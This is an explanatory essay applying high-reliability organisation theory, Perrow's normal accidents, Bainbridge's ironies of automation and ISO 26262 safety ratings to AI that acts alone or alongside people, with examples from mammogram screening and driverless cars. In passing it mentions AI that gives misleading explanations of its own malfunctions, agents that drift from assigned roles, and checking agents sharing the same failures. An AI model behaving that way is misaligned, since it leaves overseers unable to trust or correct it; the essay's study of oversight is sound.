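# High reliability in human-AI teams and in AI systems that act alone

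## What high reliability means when an AI acts alone or with people

A high-reliability organisation (HRO) is one that runs hazardous technology for long periods with very few serious accidents. The term comes from research in the 1980s on aircraft carriers, air traffic control and electrical grids.

AI now does part of the work in medicine, transport and other fields where mistakes can kill. Some AI systems act without anyone approving their actions, as when a driverless taxi brakes and turns. Others belong to a team in which people decide, check the output or take over when something goes wrong, as when a radiologist reads an X-ray with software that marks suspicious areas. The choice between these arrangements strongly affects what an organisation must do to prevent accidents and whom it can fairly hold responsible after one.

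Even when an AI system acts without a person approving each action, it is still part of an organisation, because people chose the system and have to repair it. In *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, Dietterich (2018) observes that human organisations deploy every AI system. He argues that in high-risk uses, the people and the AI together must work as a high-reliability organisation (HRO), with all five habits that researchers found in the original HROs, including close study of near misses.

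### Reliability and safety

Reliability is how consistently a system does what its designers intend, under stated conditions and over a stated time. Engineers usually express it as a probability. Safety is freedom from unacceptable harm. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, accuse researchers who study high reliability organizations (HROs) of treating reliability and safety as the same thing.

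Their example of reliability without safety is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost even though its parts worked. When the landing legs unfolded, they produced false signals. The onboard software treated these as touchdown, as its engineers had intended, and shut down the engines while the craft was still in the air. The designers had not accounted for how the legs and software would interact.

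The opposite case is an operator who breaks a procedure because following it that day would cause an accident. This operator is unreliable by the engineers' definition but makes the plant safer. Dulac and colleagues add that organisations praise such people when the deviation turns out well and punish them for unreliability when it does not.

A laboratory can measure an AI model's reliability on a set of scans, much as an engineer can measure a valve's. But testing one valve can't establish that a whole plant is safe, because safety depends on what surrounds the valve. Dietterich cites police in South Wales, who used face recognition at 15 public events to catch 234 people with outstanding arrest warrants. The software also raised 2,451 false alarms, so about 91% of the alarms were wrong. Dietterich thinks an organisation might cope with that error rate if staff check every alarm before anyone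 acts on it. An officer with the same software in a body camera would have no time to check an alarm while confronting someone believed to be armed.

### Four ways to divide one task

Breast screening is a useful running example. A radiologist looks at a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, and decides whether to call the woman back for further tests. Screening programmes have two readers look at each mammogram, although around 97% are normal, according to Vara, a Berlin company that sells AI for this work. If the AI misses a cancer, who can still catch the mistake depends on how the programme has divided the task between the AI and the radiologists.

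| Arrangement | Who detects the error | Who corrects it | How long they have |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI advises, a person decides | The radiologist, who reads the images anyway | The radiologist, by overruling the advice | Until the radiologist decides |
| The AI proposes, a person approves | The radiologist, but only by checking the proposal against the images | The radiologist, by editing or rejecting the proposal | Until approval, at whatever pace the queue allows |
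| The AI acts, a person watches and can stop it | The person watching, or an alarm that alerts them | The same person, by stopping the AI or taking over | The gap between the AI's action and its effect |
| The AI acts alone | Built-in checks at the time; failing those, an audit or a symptom months later | The software, or staff who recall the patient and repair the system | For people, no time before the result takes effect |

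Most AI in radiology still belongs in the first row. Computer-aided detection, on sale since the early 2000s, marks regions for the radiologist to inspect. Later deep-learning tools also grade how suspicious each region looks, but the radiologist still does the whole reading.

When a person's role is to approve an AI's proposal, they start from a finished answer. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration gave this designation to software from the company Aidoc that drafts report text for chest X-rays. The designation speeds up review but does not itself permit sale. If a radiologist signs such a draft without looking closely at the images, the patient gets only the software's reading.

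In the third arrangement, the person watching is a safeguard for a decision only if they can notice an error and act before it takes effect, so the time available is critical. A screening programme that posts its results a day later gives that person plenty of time to hold one back. A driver watching an automated car on a motorway may have a second or two. People often describe this arrangement as having a human "on the loop", which causes confusion because *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a US National Academies report on military uses of AI, reserves that phrase for something weaker. There it means overseeing a system so fast or so busy that nobody expects the overseer to step in before an error happens. The overseer can only switch the system off or change its behaviour in a slower, outer loop of control. By that definition, an AI with a human "on the loop" makes each decision alone.

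Breast screening now has an example of the last row. On 2 September 2026, Vara announced European certification for software that reports a mammogram as normal with no radiologist reading it. The certification covers only examinations that the software classes as clearly normal, and at least one radiologist still reads every other one, according to The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*. A single clinic can therefore use both arrangements, with the software sorting patients between them. The Next Web also points out that the main study behind the certification tested radiologists reading with AI support. Radiologists in that study could still catch cancers that the software had missed, so the results do not show what happens when no radiologist looks.

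### What makes it a team

The National Academies define a human-AI team as at least one person and at least one AI system that must collaborate and coordinate to complete a task. The result has to depend on what both do during the task. A soldier may rely on a gun, a helmet and a map, but the committee excludes all three because none of them adapts to the soldier. By the same test, the fourth arrangement is not a team while the AI works alone. Software that only marks a region on a scan is a borderline case.

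The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argues that calling software a teammate misleads users about what it can do. He prefers terms such as "supertool" that make clear the person is in control. The committee concedes that the AI of 2022 fell well short of a good teammate, but it keeps the term because it draws designers' attention to coordination and mutual backup. It also says teammates need not have equal authority or responsibility.

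Adding a person to an AI system does not by itself make it more reliable. The committee judged that a human-AI team will do better than a person or an AI alone only if people can understand and predict the AI's behaviour, trust it to the right degree, make accurate decisions using its input, and control it in time.

### Where the human work goes

To make the word "autonomous" more precise, the committee asks whom a system is autonomous from and what it is autonomous to do. Vara's software is autonomous from the reading radiologist when it reports normal examinations, but not from the rest of the clinic or from the company. A second system, ATMON, tracks changes in the X-ray equipment, daily performance signals, and the site's cancer detection and recall rates. If these go outside set limits, ATMON returns the whole site to full reading by radiologists.

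People therefore still have work to do before, during and after a task that an AI does alone. Beforehand, someone decides what counts as "clearly normal" and how far the numbers may drift. During the task, someone may help remotely, as when a driverless taxi service's staff advise a car that is stuck. Others maintain the equipment, and after a failure somebody has to find the affected patients. Whether an AI acts alone or in a team affects when people do this work and how much time they have for it.

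Moving work from radiologists to software can also hide the continued need for radiologists. The fallback is whoever or whatever must bring the system to a safe state when the AI can no longer do its task, and here it is full reading by radiologists. Vara presents its product as an answer to a shortage of radiologists. If a programme let its staff shrink because the software was doing so well, it would not have enough radiologists to take over when the software failed.

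### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, examined industrial plants and flight decks where automatic control ran the process and a human operator stood by in case of trouble. She argued that the more advanced the automation, the more may depend on the operator, and that the automation itself leaves the operator less fit for the job.

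A designer who regards operators as unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves them only the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. Their two remaining jobs are to watch the automatic system and to take over when it fails.

An operator who takes over from automation needs skills that they no longer practise. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while a novice makes it swing back and forth around the target. After a long period of only watching, the experienced operator may control the plant like a novice. Knowledge of how the plant behaves also fades with disuse. Something has probably already gone wrong when the operator takes over, so they need more skill than usual. Bainbridge noted a concern that the automated plants of the day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would never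 acquire.

The operator also lacks a current understanding of the process. Under manual control, operators might arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who must respond to an alarm at once does not have that time. The missing understanding is close to what later researchers call situation awareness, which means knowing what is happening in a system, what it means and what is likely to happen next. The National Academies take their version from the engineer Mica Endsley, who treats these as three levels. An operator who sees that a pressure is rising but has no idea why has reached only the first level.

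People are also poor at monitoring automated systems. Experiments on vigilance have shown that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display where very little happens. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Requiring operators to keep a log helps little, because people can copy out readings without taking them in. More fundamentally, if the computer was given the job because it decides faster and uses more information than the operator, the operator cannot check its decisions as it makes them.

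Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training, because daily work gives operators no practice. The National Academies cite later research that found a similar pattern and called it the "lumberjack effect". More automation improves results while all is well but makes people more dependent on it, so they may cope worse when it fails. *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, an opinion article in *Communications of the ACM*, extends this concern to present-day AI. As an example of a bad takeover, it cites China Airlines Flight 006. In 1985, the flight's crew relied on the autopilot during an engine failure and became disoriented, and the plane fell about 30,000 feet.

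It is less certain how far the argument applies beyond cockpits and control rooms. Reading scans involves little manual control, so it has no obvious equivalent of the swinging process, though knowledge could plausibly fade there too. Much also depends on whether the work can stop. Where a shutdown is easy and cheap, Bainbridge would have the system shut itself down. Mammogram software can do something similar by passing a doubtful examination to a radiologist, but an aircraft in flight has no such option.

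Bainbridge argued that failures that unfold within seconds need a reliable automatic response, however much it costs. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thought they should not build the process. Her paper, which also explains why people make poor backups, therefore gives a reason to leave them out when a response is needed within seconds. Some US Air Force fighters have a system that takes over the controls when a crash into the ground is imminent. The National Academies report that it has saved several lives and may also make pilots complacent.

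### Following a wrong recommendation

A radiologist who reads every image stays in practice and knows the case, which removes much of Bainbridge's problem but leaves automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation when other available evidence shows it is wrong. This bias produces errors of commission, when someone acts on bad advice, and errors of omission, when someone overlooks a problem because the software did not flag it. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed experiments on automation bias and the related problem of complacency, in which people stop checking automation while other tasks compete for their attention. They found that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not cure it.

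The effect can be large. A 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build confidence. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The AI was simulated, and few clinics would keep a product that erred in 30% of cases, so these percentages do not transfer to practice. The experiment does show that trained readers can follow a wrong suggestion even with the evidence in front of them.

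False alarms can mislead in the same way. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in a blood vessel. When the AI flagged a harmless feature, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, down from 19 of 30 without the AI. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the AI. Experience protected readers fully in this experiment but only partly against the wrong mammogram suggestions, and both experiments had too few readers to show how far a hospital can rely on experience.

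## What theories of accidents and reliable organisations imply for AI

In 1979 a small fault at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania turned into a crisis within hours because the operators misunderstood what the plant was doing. The sociologist Charles Perrow concluded that some technologies will have accidents like this however well people run them. In his 1984 book he called these "normal accidents" because the design of the system makes them unavoidable in the long run, even if they are rare.

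### Perrow's argument

Perrow blamed a combination of two properties. Interactive complexity means that parts of a system can affect each other in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot see or quickly understand. Tight coupling means that one part's failure spreads to others before anyone can intervene. A university is complex too, but its parts are loosely connected, so people usually have time to work out what went wrong.

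Perrow thinks that reorganising the staff does not solve the problem. In *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, Williams and Yampolskiy (2021) summarise the dilemma: letting local staff decide loosens the coupling but adds complexity, and central control does the reverse. Extra safety devices may not help either, because each one is another part that can interact with the rest. Dulac and colleagues give the example of the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan. In 1966 a piece of zirconium that engineers had added for safety broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.

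Williams and Yampolskiy expect more normal accidents as AI components become more complex and take on larger roles, because operators will understand less of what the whole system is doing. Coupling depends partly on how an organisation uses the AI. A radiologist who must sign every report adds a delay in which someone can catch a mistake, and software that clears mammograms by itself removes that delay. Shared software also couples clinics to one another, because a faulty update can reach all of them on the same day, whereas one radiologist's bad habit affects only that radiologist's patients.

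### The reply from aircraft carriers

A group at the University of California, Berkeley, thought Perrow was too pessimistic. Karlene Roberts, Todd La Porte and Gene Rochlin began the group's research in the mid-1980s, according to Roberts's *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, and their studies gave high-reliability organisations their name. Karl Weick soon joined them.

Their best-known case is the US Navy's aircraft carriers. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, followed two carriers under a total of four captains. Almost all of a carrier's crew changed about every forty months, and much of the knowledge needed to run the ship existed only in the crew's heads. Before each landing, sailors must set four engines to match the aircraft's weight and speed. These engines control the cables that stop the aircraft. Despite the turnover,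 by April 1987 the USS Enterprise had no record of losing an aircraft to a wrong setting in 250,000 landings, which involved about a million settings.

The researchers estimated that serious uncorrected errors occurred in about one in a million settings across the fleet. They relied on the memory of experienced crew, who thought there had been six or seven such errors in twenty years. The Navy did not record wrong settings that somebody corrected in time, so nobody knows how many near misses there were.

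Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld condensed the research into five principles in a 1999 paper. Each describes something people do, so each raises a practical problem when an AI system works alone.

### The five principles, with and without people

*Preoccupation with failure* means treating a small lapse as a possible sign of a larger fault, and a long quiet period as a reason to look harder. The Field Guide's *Organizing for High Reliability*, a summary of the 1999 paper, recounts how a sailor received a commendation for reporting a lost tool, although the report grounded all the aircraft. The equivalent in a breast-screening team is for a radiologist to record each disagreement with the AI, and for a colleague to read those records even when no patient was harmed. If a clinic records few disagreements, its software may be excellent, or its radiologists may have stopped checking.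 The 1999 paper cites research by Amy Edmondson, who found that better-led nursing units reported more errors because their staff were more open about them.

When the AI reads a mammogram alone, the clinic no longer sees disagreements between the AI and a radiologist, which were its main source of near misses. Software such as Vara's ATMON can watch for changes in the cancer detection rate, but a missed cancer is recorded as a normal result until the patient develops symptoms or someone rereads the image. To find out whether the AI missed cancers in a month with no apparent problems, someone has to reread examinations that it did not flag.

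*Reluctance to simplify* is the habit of continuing to consider several explanations of an event. On the carriers, young officers arrived with new ideas while long-serving chief petty officers argued for tradition, and Rochlin and colleagues thought that these disagreements kept even standard procedures under scrutiny. In *Managing the Unexpected*, Weick and Sutcliffe (2007) contrast this with NASA's response when debris hit the space shuttle Columbia during its last launch. Top managers classed the strike as "almost in-family", meaning a kind of event they thought they broadly understood.

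A human-AI team gets a second interpretation only if the person forms one. The radiologists who followed wrong suggestions in Dratsch's mammogram experiment were, in effect, repeating the AI's view. If the AI acts alone, a second interpretation has to come from other software. Dietterich recommends combining diverse models so that one model's error does not decide the outcome, but this works only if the models don't share the same flaws. Dulac and colleagues describe an airliner that lost oil pressure in all three engines at once because mechanics had left the same kind of seal off each of them. Three models trained on the same scans could likewise make the same error, and their agreement could be mistaken for independent confirmation.

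*Sensitivity to operations* means having people who know what is happening now. As many as a dozen people around the ship might listen as crew members called out the landing settings. Rochlin and colleagues found that experienced listeners were monitoring for deviations in what sounded to an outsider like chatter, and that they reacted almost instantly to anything that did not fit.

This is hard to reproduce in a team whose members mostly watch software, for the reasons Bainbridge gave. A person who rarely does the task has a weaker sense of what to expect, and so is less likely to notice a deviation. When the AI works alone, the organisation depends on what the system reports about itself, and more reporting is not always better. Williams and Yampolskiy note that conflicting readings from two pressure gauges added to the confusion at Three Mile Island. They argue that an AI that reports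 only that it has malfunctioned is easier to repair than one that gives a misleading explanation.

*Commitment to resilience* is the ability to contain an error and recover from it. Weick and Sutcliffe write that high-reliability organisations make errors but are not disabled by them. Most aircraft carrier officers could do several jobs besides their own in an emergency, so the ship had backups without spare crew.

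Weick and Sutcliffe's main example of failure is a fire that the US National Park Service lit in New Mexico in May 2000 to clear dry undergrowth. The burn plan relied on reserve firefighters on standby. At three in the morning, with most of the crew exhausted and sent home, the man in charge asked for twenty fresh people. The dispatcher said he would have to wait for a supervisor. One side took "standby" to mean people somewhere in the area, and the other took it to mean people who were free to come at once. The relief crew arrived at eleven, the fire escaped at one in the afternoon, and it eventually destroyed 235 homes.

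A screening programme that relies on radiologists as its backup can overestimate how many are available, because a list of qualified names does not show who is free that week. A human-AI team has some protection because its human members already work on the cases. An AI that acts alone needs its backup so rarely that a shortage of radiologists could go unnoticed for years.

The fifth principle, *deference to expertise*, lets whoever knows most about a problem make the decision, whatever their rank. The 1999 paper called it "underspecification of structures". On a carrier's flight deck, even the lowest-ranking sailor had the authority and the duty to suspend flight operations if they saw a danger, without asking a superior. The Navy did not punish a sailor who turned out to be wrong.

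The right to speak up helps little if people do not use it. The newsletter of the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation, APSF (2003), describes how the sonar operator and a control technician on the US submarine Greeneville did not question their commanding officer's actions, although their jobs required them to. According to the article, the crew went from high to low reliability within hours.

In a clinic, deference to expertise would mean that the technician who takes the X-rays can stop the AI after noticing that a new machine produces odd images. An AI working alone has no such colleague. It can halt when its inputs or results cross a preset limit, or hand over a case that it identifies as too difficult. Otherwise the warning must come from outside, perhaps from a family doctor whose patient has a lump despite a recent normal result. That doctor needs a way to reach someone who can switch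 the system off.

### Dietterich's three lessons

Dietterich's 2018 note draws three lessons for AI from research on high-reliability organisations. It is a short argument without an experiment, and it covers both how to design AI and whether to use it.

Dietterich's first lesson describes what a high-reliability team of people and machines would require of the AI. The AI should look for anomalies, near misses and side effects in its own behaviour, in the human team and in the surroundings. It should keep revising its plans as events unfold, so that people and software can improvise together. People should be able to predict what it will do. It should guard against bad outcomes in case its model of the world is wrong. It should also keep track of what it and each operator are good at, so that it can send a problem to the right person.

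Dietterich's second lesson is that nobody should deploy AI where the surrounding organisation cannot achieve high reliability. He gives the example of the South Wales police, whose face-recognition alarms were mostly false. Working out how likely the software is to wrongly flag a passer-by would also require the number of faces scanned. Dietterich attributes the high share of false alarms to a low threshold, since police who want to miss no wanted person must accept many weak matches. He suggests the force could manage these errors with safeguards he finds easy to imagine, such as having people check every alarm and regularly vetting the warrant list. But he says he does not know the force's procedures, so the example illustrates how an organisation might handle an unreliable tool and is not evidence that this force did so.

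Dietterich's third lesson is that AI systems should monitor the people around them for signs of overconfidence, complacency or hubris, and should have the power to halt operations if they find them. He does not explain how software would measure hubris. A team that relies on software to detect its complacency could also become complacent about that software. For an AI that acts alone, the people to monitor would be those who maintain and audit it. Monitoring them may be easier, because software can readily detect that nobody has opened an audit report for a month.

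Dietterich's military example comes from Paul Scharre's book *Army of None*. In 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes, which carried the automated Aegis air-defence system, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed everyone on board. Scharre reports that the Navy afterwards adopted the practices of high-reliability organisations (HROs) on its Aegis cruisers. He suggests that a military needs to be an HRO before it can safely deploy autonomous weapons.

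Dulac and colleagues draw a less encouraging conclusion from the same disaster. They take the Vincennes as a sign that combat erodes the reliability the Berkeley group observed on carriers in peacetime. This is a problem for Scharre's proposal, because autonomous weapons are meant for combat. Dulac and colleagues also attribute the grounding of the USS Enterprise to combat conditions, but this example is weaker, because Rochlin and colleagues place it off San Diego and suspect that a demanding training exercise contributed.

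### When the organisation is made of AI agents

Dietterich had in mind AI inside a human organisation. Some newer systems consist of several AI agents that divide a job among themselves, and engineers can arrange those agents much as a manager arranges staff. Xian, Gabison and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* that organisation science can make such systems more reliable if engineers adapt it to how agents differ from employees.

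AI agents differ considerably from human workers. They have no bodies and no human upbringing. A user or provider sets their goals, and their incentives come from a reward function rather than an employment contract. Agents built on language models may not keep to an assigned role through a long exchange. Several agents can also share one long-term memory, which has no exact equivalent among people. These differences directly affect the HRO principles. For example, a commendation encourages sailors to report lost tools, but it would not encourage an agent to do so unless the agent's training or instructions made reporting worthwhile.

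Xian and colleagues recommend balancing abilities among the agents so that the system makes consistent decisions when the same problem recurs. They want engineers to weigh the benefit of each added agent against the extra monitoring it requires. They would manage the agents by combining internal mechanisms, such as self-criticism and debate, with external ones, such as human feedback and limits on internet access. They note that debate among agents, like conflict in human groups, can improve decisions but can turn into an echo chamber if badly managed.

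They also sketch how a team of coding agents could follow the five HRO principles.

| Principle | Proposed change for coding agents |
|---|---|
| Preoccupation with failure | Give the highest reward when the whole program runs, and little or none for single steps |
| Reluctance to simplify | Accept a change only after running it |
| Sensitivity to operations | Have several agents examine critical parts of the code, for example through debate |
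| Commitment to resilience | Assign a separate agent to find and fix bugs |
| Deference to expertise | Let a subordinate agent refuse the lead agent's instruction, especially when a task is unsafe |

Xian and colleagues did not test these proposals. The last resembles the flight-deck practice. The first seems a poor match because HROs learn from near misses, while an agent rewarded only for the final result gets the same reward for a lucky success as for a sound one. A program can also run without errors and still cause harm.

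The measure of success that the paper uses has a similar weakness. Xian and colleagues call an organisational principle constructive if the system's expected performance over a set of tasks is higher with it than with a baseline principle:

E[R(S; H)] > E[R(S; H₀)]

Here S is the system, R is its performance score, H is the new principle and H₀ is the baseline. An average of this kind can rise while the rare disasters that high-reliability organisations exist to prevent become more likely, unless the score penalises those disasters very heavily.

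The paper is more persuasive on how agents fail. It cites research that found the same failure patterns across many runs, and Xian and colleagues infer that engineers can find and fix the causes. This is an advantage over people, whom an organisation must retrain one at a time. But shared failure patterns also mean that many copies of an agent may make the same mistake at once, including copies meant to check the others.

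### Does the theory hold up?

The Berkeley group chose organisations with good safety records and looked for practices they shared. In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) object that this cannot show that the practices caused the good records, because organisations with many accidents might have had the same practices. Roberts concedes that the units the group studied did not necessarily represent their whole organisations.

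Whether an organisation has a good safety record depends on how safety is measured. Roberts proposed calling an organisation highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and did not. Dulac and colleagues reply that a dangerous activity could fail at any second, so an organisation could pass this test and still have accidents every day. They would instead compare accident rates for the same activity over the same period. They add that carrier landings have a higher accident rate than many other high-risk activities.

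Leveson and colleagues also doubt that the Berkeley cases contradict Perrow. They argue that air traffic control is safe because its designers deliberately made it loosely coupled, dividing the sky into sectors and keeping aircraft far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake. Carriers in peacetime can delay or divert aircraft. Rochlin and colleagues had themselves noted that air traffic controllers stay well away from the limits, but they thought carriers operated close to them.

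When a sailor stops flight operations on a carrier, calling off a landing is almost always safe because the aircraft can circle over a nearly empty sea and try again. Leveson and colleagues point out that at a busy airport, pilots who broke off a landing have come too close to aircraft taking off from a crossing runway. Similarly, halting an AI system is only as safe as the state it halts in. Mammogram software can pass a case to a radiologist with little risk, but a driverless car that stops in a fast lane creates a new hazard.

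Two other features of the Berkeley cases rarely apply to AI. La Porte and Paula Consolini described HROs as having nearly full knowledge of their technology and relatively stable technical processes. AI developers cannot fully explain how a large neural network reaches its outputs, and they replace their models often. Safety was also nearly the whole purpose of air traffic control and of peacetime flight operations. A company that sells AI has other goals, and Leveson and colleagues doubt that declaring safety the top priority resolves the conflict between safety and such goals. Before the Columbia accident, for example, NASA gave shuttle staff a screensaver that counted down the seconds to a construction deadline for the space station.

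Some of the best evidence for Perrow's theory comes from nuclear weapons. According to a review of *The Limits of Safety*, the political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories on the US military's record, including the Cuban missile crisis and the crash of a B-52 bomber near Thule in Greenland. His book describes false warnings during the crisis that led pilots and radar operators to believe the country was under attack. In another incident, an unstable pilot deliberately turned on the two arming switches for his aircraft's nuclear bombs.

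Sagan's conference paper *Limits of safety* gives three reasons why such organisations cannot become as safe as the Berkeley group hoped. Redundant devices in a complex system often share hidden weaknesses. In a tightly coupled system, one failure quickly causes others. People with careers or departments to protect do not learn freely from near misses. The last reason applies to AI whether or not a person approves its actions, because the company that holds the incident records may lose customers by publishing them.

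Leveson and colleagues think that Sagan's cases can support either side. A reader can take them as evidence of how close the world came to disaster or, since no nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident, of how well the layers of protection worked. They also criticise Perrow for classing whole industries as complex and tightly coupled, although engineers can design two plants in one industry quite differently. Perrow admitted that he might have inferred an industry's coupling partly from its accidents, which would make the theory circular. Because he treated redundancy as the main route to safety, he overlooked simpler measures such as removing a hazardous material or separating parts that need not be connected.

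"Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations" argues that the Berkeley group confuses reliability with safety, and that Perrow does too, because he defined an accident as starting from a failure. Neither approach explains the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, in which sound parts combined badly. Sound decisions can combine badly too. In the Zeebrugge ferry disaster, different people made decisions about the ship, the harbour, the cargo and the timetable without knowing how these would combine. A local expert with full authority to act could not have seen the combination either. An AI agent that carries out its own task perfectly may be equally unable to see how its actions combine with other decisions.

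Defenders of HRO research have several replies. Weick and Sutcliffe say they are interested mainly in the practices that keep people alert, rather than in outcomes. This partly answers the complaint that they chose organisations that had already succeeded, but it leaves open whether alertness prevents accidents. A stronger reply in the 1999 paper, according to The Field Guide, is that complexity and coupling can change, because attentive people come to understand more of the system and find places to interrupt it. On this view, the crew partly creates the loose coupling of a carrier deck. If that is right, removing people from a task can tighten the coupling even when the equipment stays the same.

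Williams and Yampolskiy describe how Samir Shrivastava and colleagues tried to reconcile the two theories by looking at how organisations change over time. An organisation may start with well-trained staff who follow good procedures. A good record then makes staff complacent, and they adapt the procedures to save effort, until each group works in its own way. Accidents remain manageable until an emergency requires close coordination that nobody has practised, and the operators then find the system as incomprehensible as Perrow feared.

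An AI service with a long clean record seems especially exposed to this kind of drift, since its managers can keep cutting the staff who audit it. However, HRO theorists could explain any accident this way, by saying that the organisation had stopped behaving like an HRO, and then no accident would count against their theory. To test the theory, someone would have to judge an organisation's practices before an accident happens.

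In *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (2022), Carl Macrae, who studies organisational safety, reanalysed the published investigations of the 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian. He sorted the sources of risk into five domains: structural, organisational, technological, epistemic (what people knew or failed to know) and cultural. Four of the five lie largely outside the software, which fits Dietterich's view that an organisation deploys every AI system. But Macrae's study has the same drawback as studies of successes alone, because without a comparison with companies whose test cars did not kill anyone, it cannot show which of the weaknesses caused the crash.

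## How safety engineering sets requirements with and without a person in control

Unlike these theories, safety standards specify how reliable a part such as a steering motor has to be, and many of them count the person at the controls as one of the protections. The clearest case is ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of vehicle electronics, because it gives the driver's ability to correct a fault a separate score. With nobody driving, that score gets worse and the manufacturer must meet a stricter requirement.

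### How ISO 26262 rates a hazard

An engineer who follows ISO 26262 scores a malfunction in a given driving situation on three scales. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (injuries that may well be fatal). Exposure runs from E0 to E4, based on how often vehicles are in that situation. Controllability runs from C0, where people can generally avoid the harm, to C3, where they can avoid it only with difficulty or not at all.

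Together the scores give an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D, with D the strictest. The standard sets this out in a table, but *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) describes a shortcut that gives the same answer. Add the three numbers:

S + E + C = 10 → ASIL D; 9 → ASIL C; 8 → ASIL B; 7 → ASIL A

A hazard with a lower total, or a zero for any score, needs only ordinary quality management. A fault that could kill people may therefore get a low rating if drivers can easily correct it.

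### The same hazard with and without a driver

Becker, Yount and colleagues (2018) applied this method to a generic system that detects lane markings and steers to keep the car between them. They wrote their report, *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System*, for the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

One hazard in the study is that the system switches itself off without warning. In the case scored here, this happens at 100 to 130 km/h on a divided highway, and the car drifts off the road into something solid. The scores for a supervising driver come from NHTSA's appendices to the study, and those for a driverless car come from applying the study's rule for vehicles that need no driver to the same crash.

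| | Driver supervising | No driver |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | S3 | S3 |
| Exposure | E4 | E4 |
| Controllability | C1 | C3 |
| Total | 8 | 10 |
| Required level | ASIL B | ASIL D |

The crash would be equally bad in both cars, and both are equally likely to be on such a road, so the difference in controllability alone raises the requirement by two levels.

The C3 score is a cautious assumption. Becker and colleagues found no clear guidance in ISO 26262 on scoring controllability for highly automated vehicles. They chose C3, the worst score, because some designs have no steering wheel and no rule required a second system that could make up for the failure. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) likewise calls controllability "potentially problematic" for vehicles without a crew. C3 may be a little harsh, because the standard's definition also counts the reactions of people outside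 the car, and a pedestrian can sometimes step aside.

Safety requirements depend less on whether somebody sits in the driver's seat than on whether they are ready to act. Becker and colleagues gave two ratings to the sudden loss of lane centring in cars where the system controls both steering and speed while the driver supervises. It gets ASIL B if the design keeps the driver engaged, but ASIL D, the same as with no driver at all, if the design lets the driver's attention lapse. They made this distinction because drivers had reportedly misused such systems despite warnings in the owner's manual.

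An attentive driver does not lower every rating. The study also considers a system that steers too far and drives the car out of its lane, a hazard rated ASIL D even with an engaged driver. A D requires a total of 10, so at least one situation must have scored C3 with someone at the wheel. The study assumes no limit on how hard the system can steer, and a driver may have no time to correct a sudden swerve.

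A stricter rating for the automation also affects the existing parts of the car that it relies on. *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) points out that engineers must reanalyse these parts because they inherit a higher ASIL than their designers planned for. For example, a steering system that was adequate with a driver as backup may be inadequate without one.

A manufacturer that cannot count on a driver can still lower the other two scores. *Functional Safety Analysis for Infrastructure-Enabled Depot Autonomy System* (2026) rates driverless vehicles in a depot separately for speeds below 10 mph and speeds up to 25 mph, and for areas with restricted access and areas where people walk freely. Slow vehicles do less damage, and fences keep people out of their way. Vara similarly reduces risk by limiting which mammograms its software may clear.

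### Who has to act when the automation fails

The usual terms for how a person and an automated system share the driving come from J3016, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (latest revision 2026). It defines six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5. At Level 2 the system controls steering and speed, while the driver supervises continually and intervenes when needed. At Level 3 the system does all the driving under defined conditions, but a person must take over after an alert or an evident malfunction. At Level 4 the system also does all the driving under defined conditions, but it must deal with its own failures. Level 5 extends this to all conditions in which people can drive.

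At Level 2, then, an AI acts while a person watches, and at Level 4 it acts alone. Level 3 is harder to classify because its fallback is a person who does not have to watch the road, whom J3016 calls a fallback-ready user. Connected Automated Driving's *DDT fallback-ready user* (2025) explains that this user must be qualified, able to drive and receptive to the system's requests. How quickly people can take over has to be measured in experiments.

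The levels describe the roles that a design assigns, even when people don't perform them. In J3016's example, a driver who stops monitoring the road while using cruise control still has the role of driver. A Level 2 car therefore stays at Level 2 when its driver is inattentive, although Becker and colleagues would rate some of its hazards like those of a driverless car. An organisation that looks only at the level could believe it has a human safeguard when nobody is paying attention.

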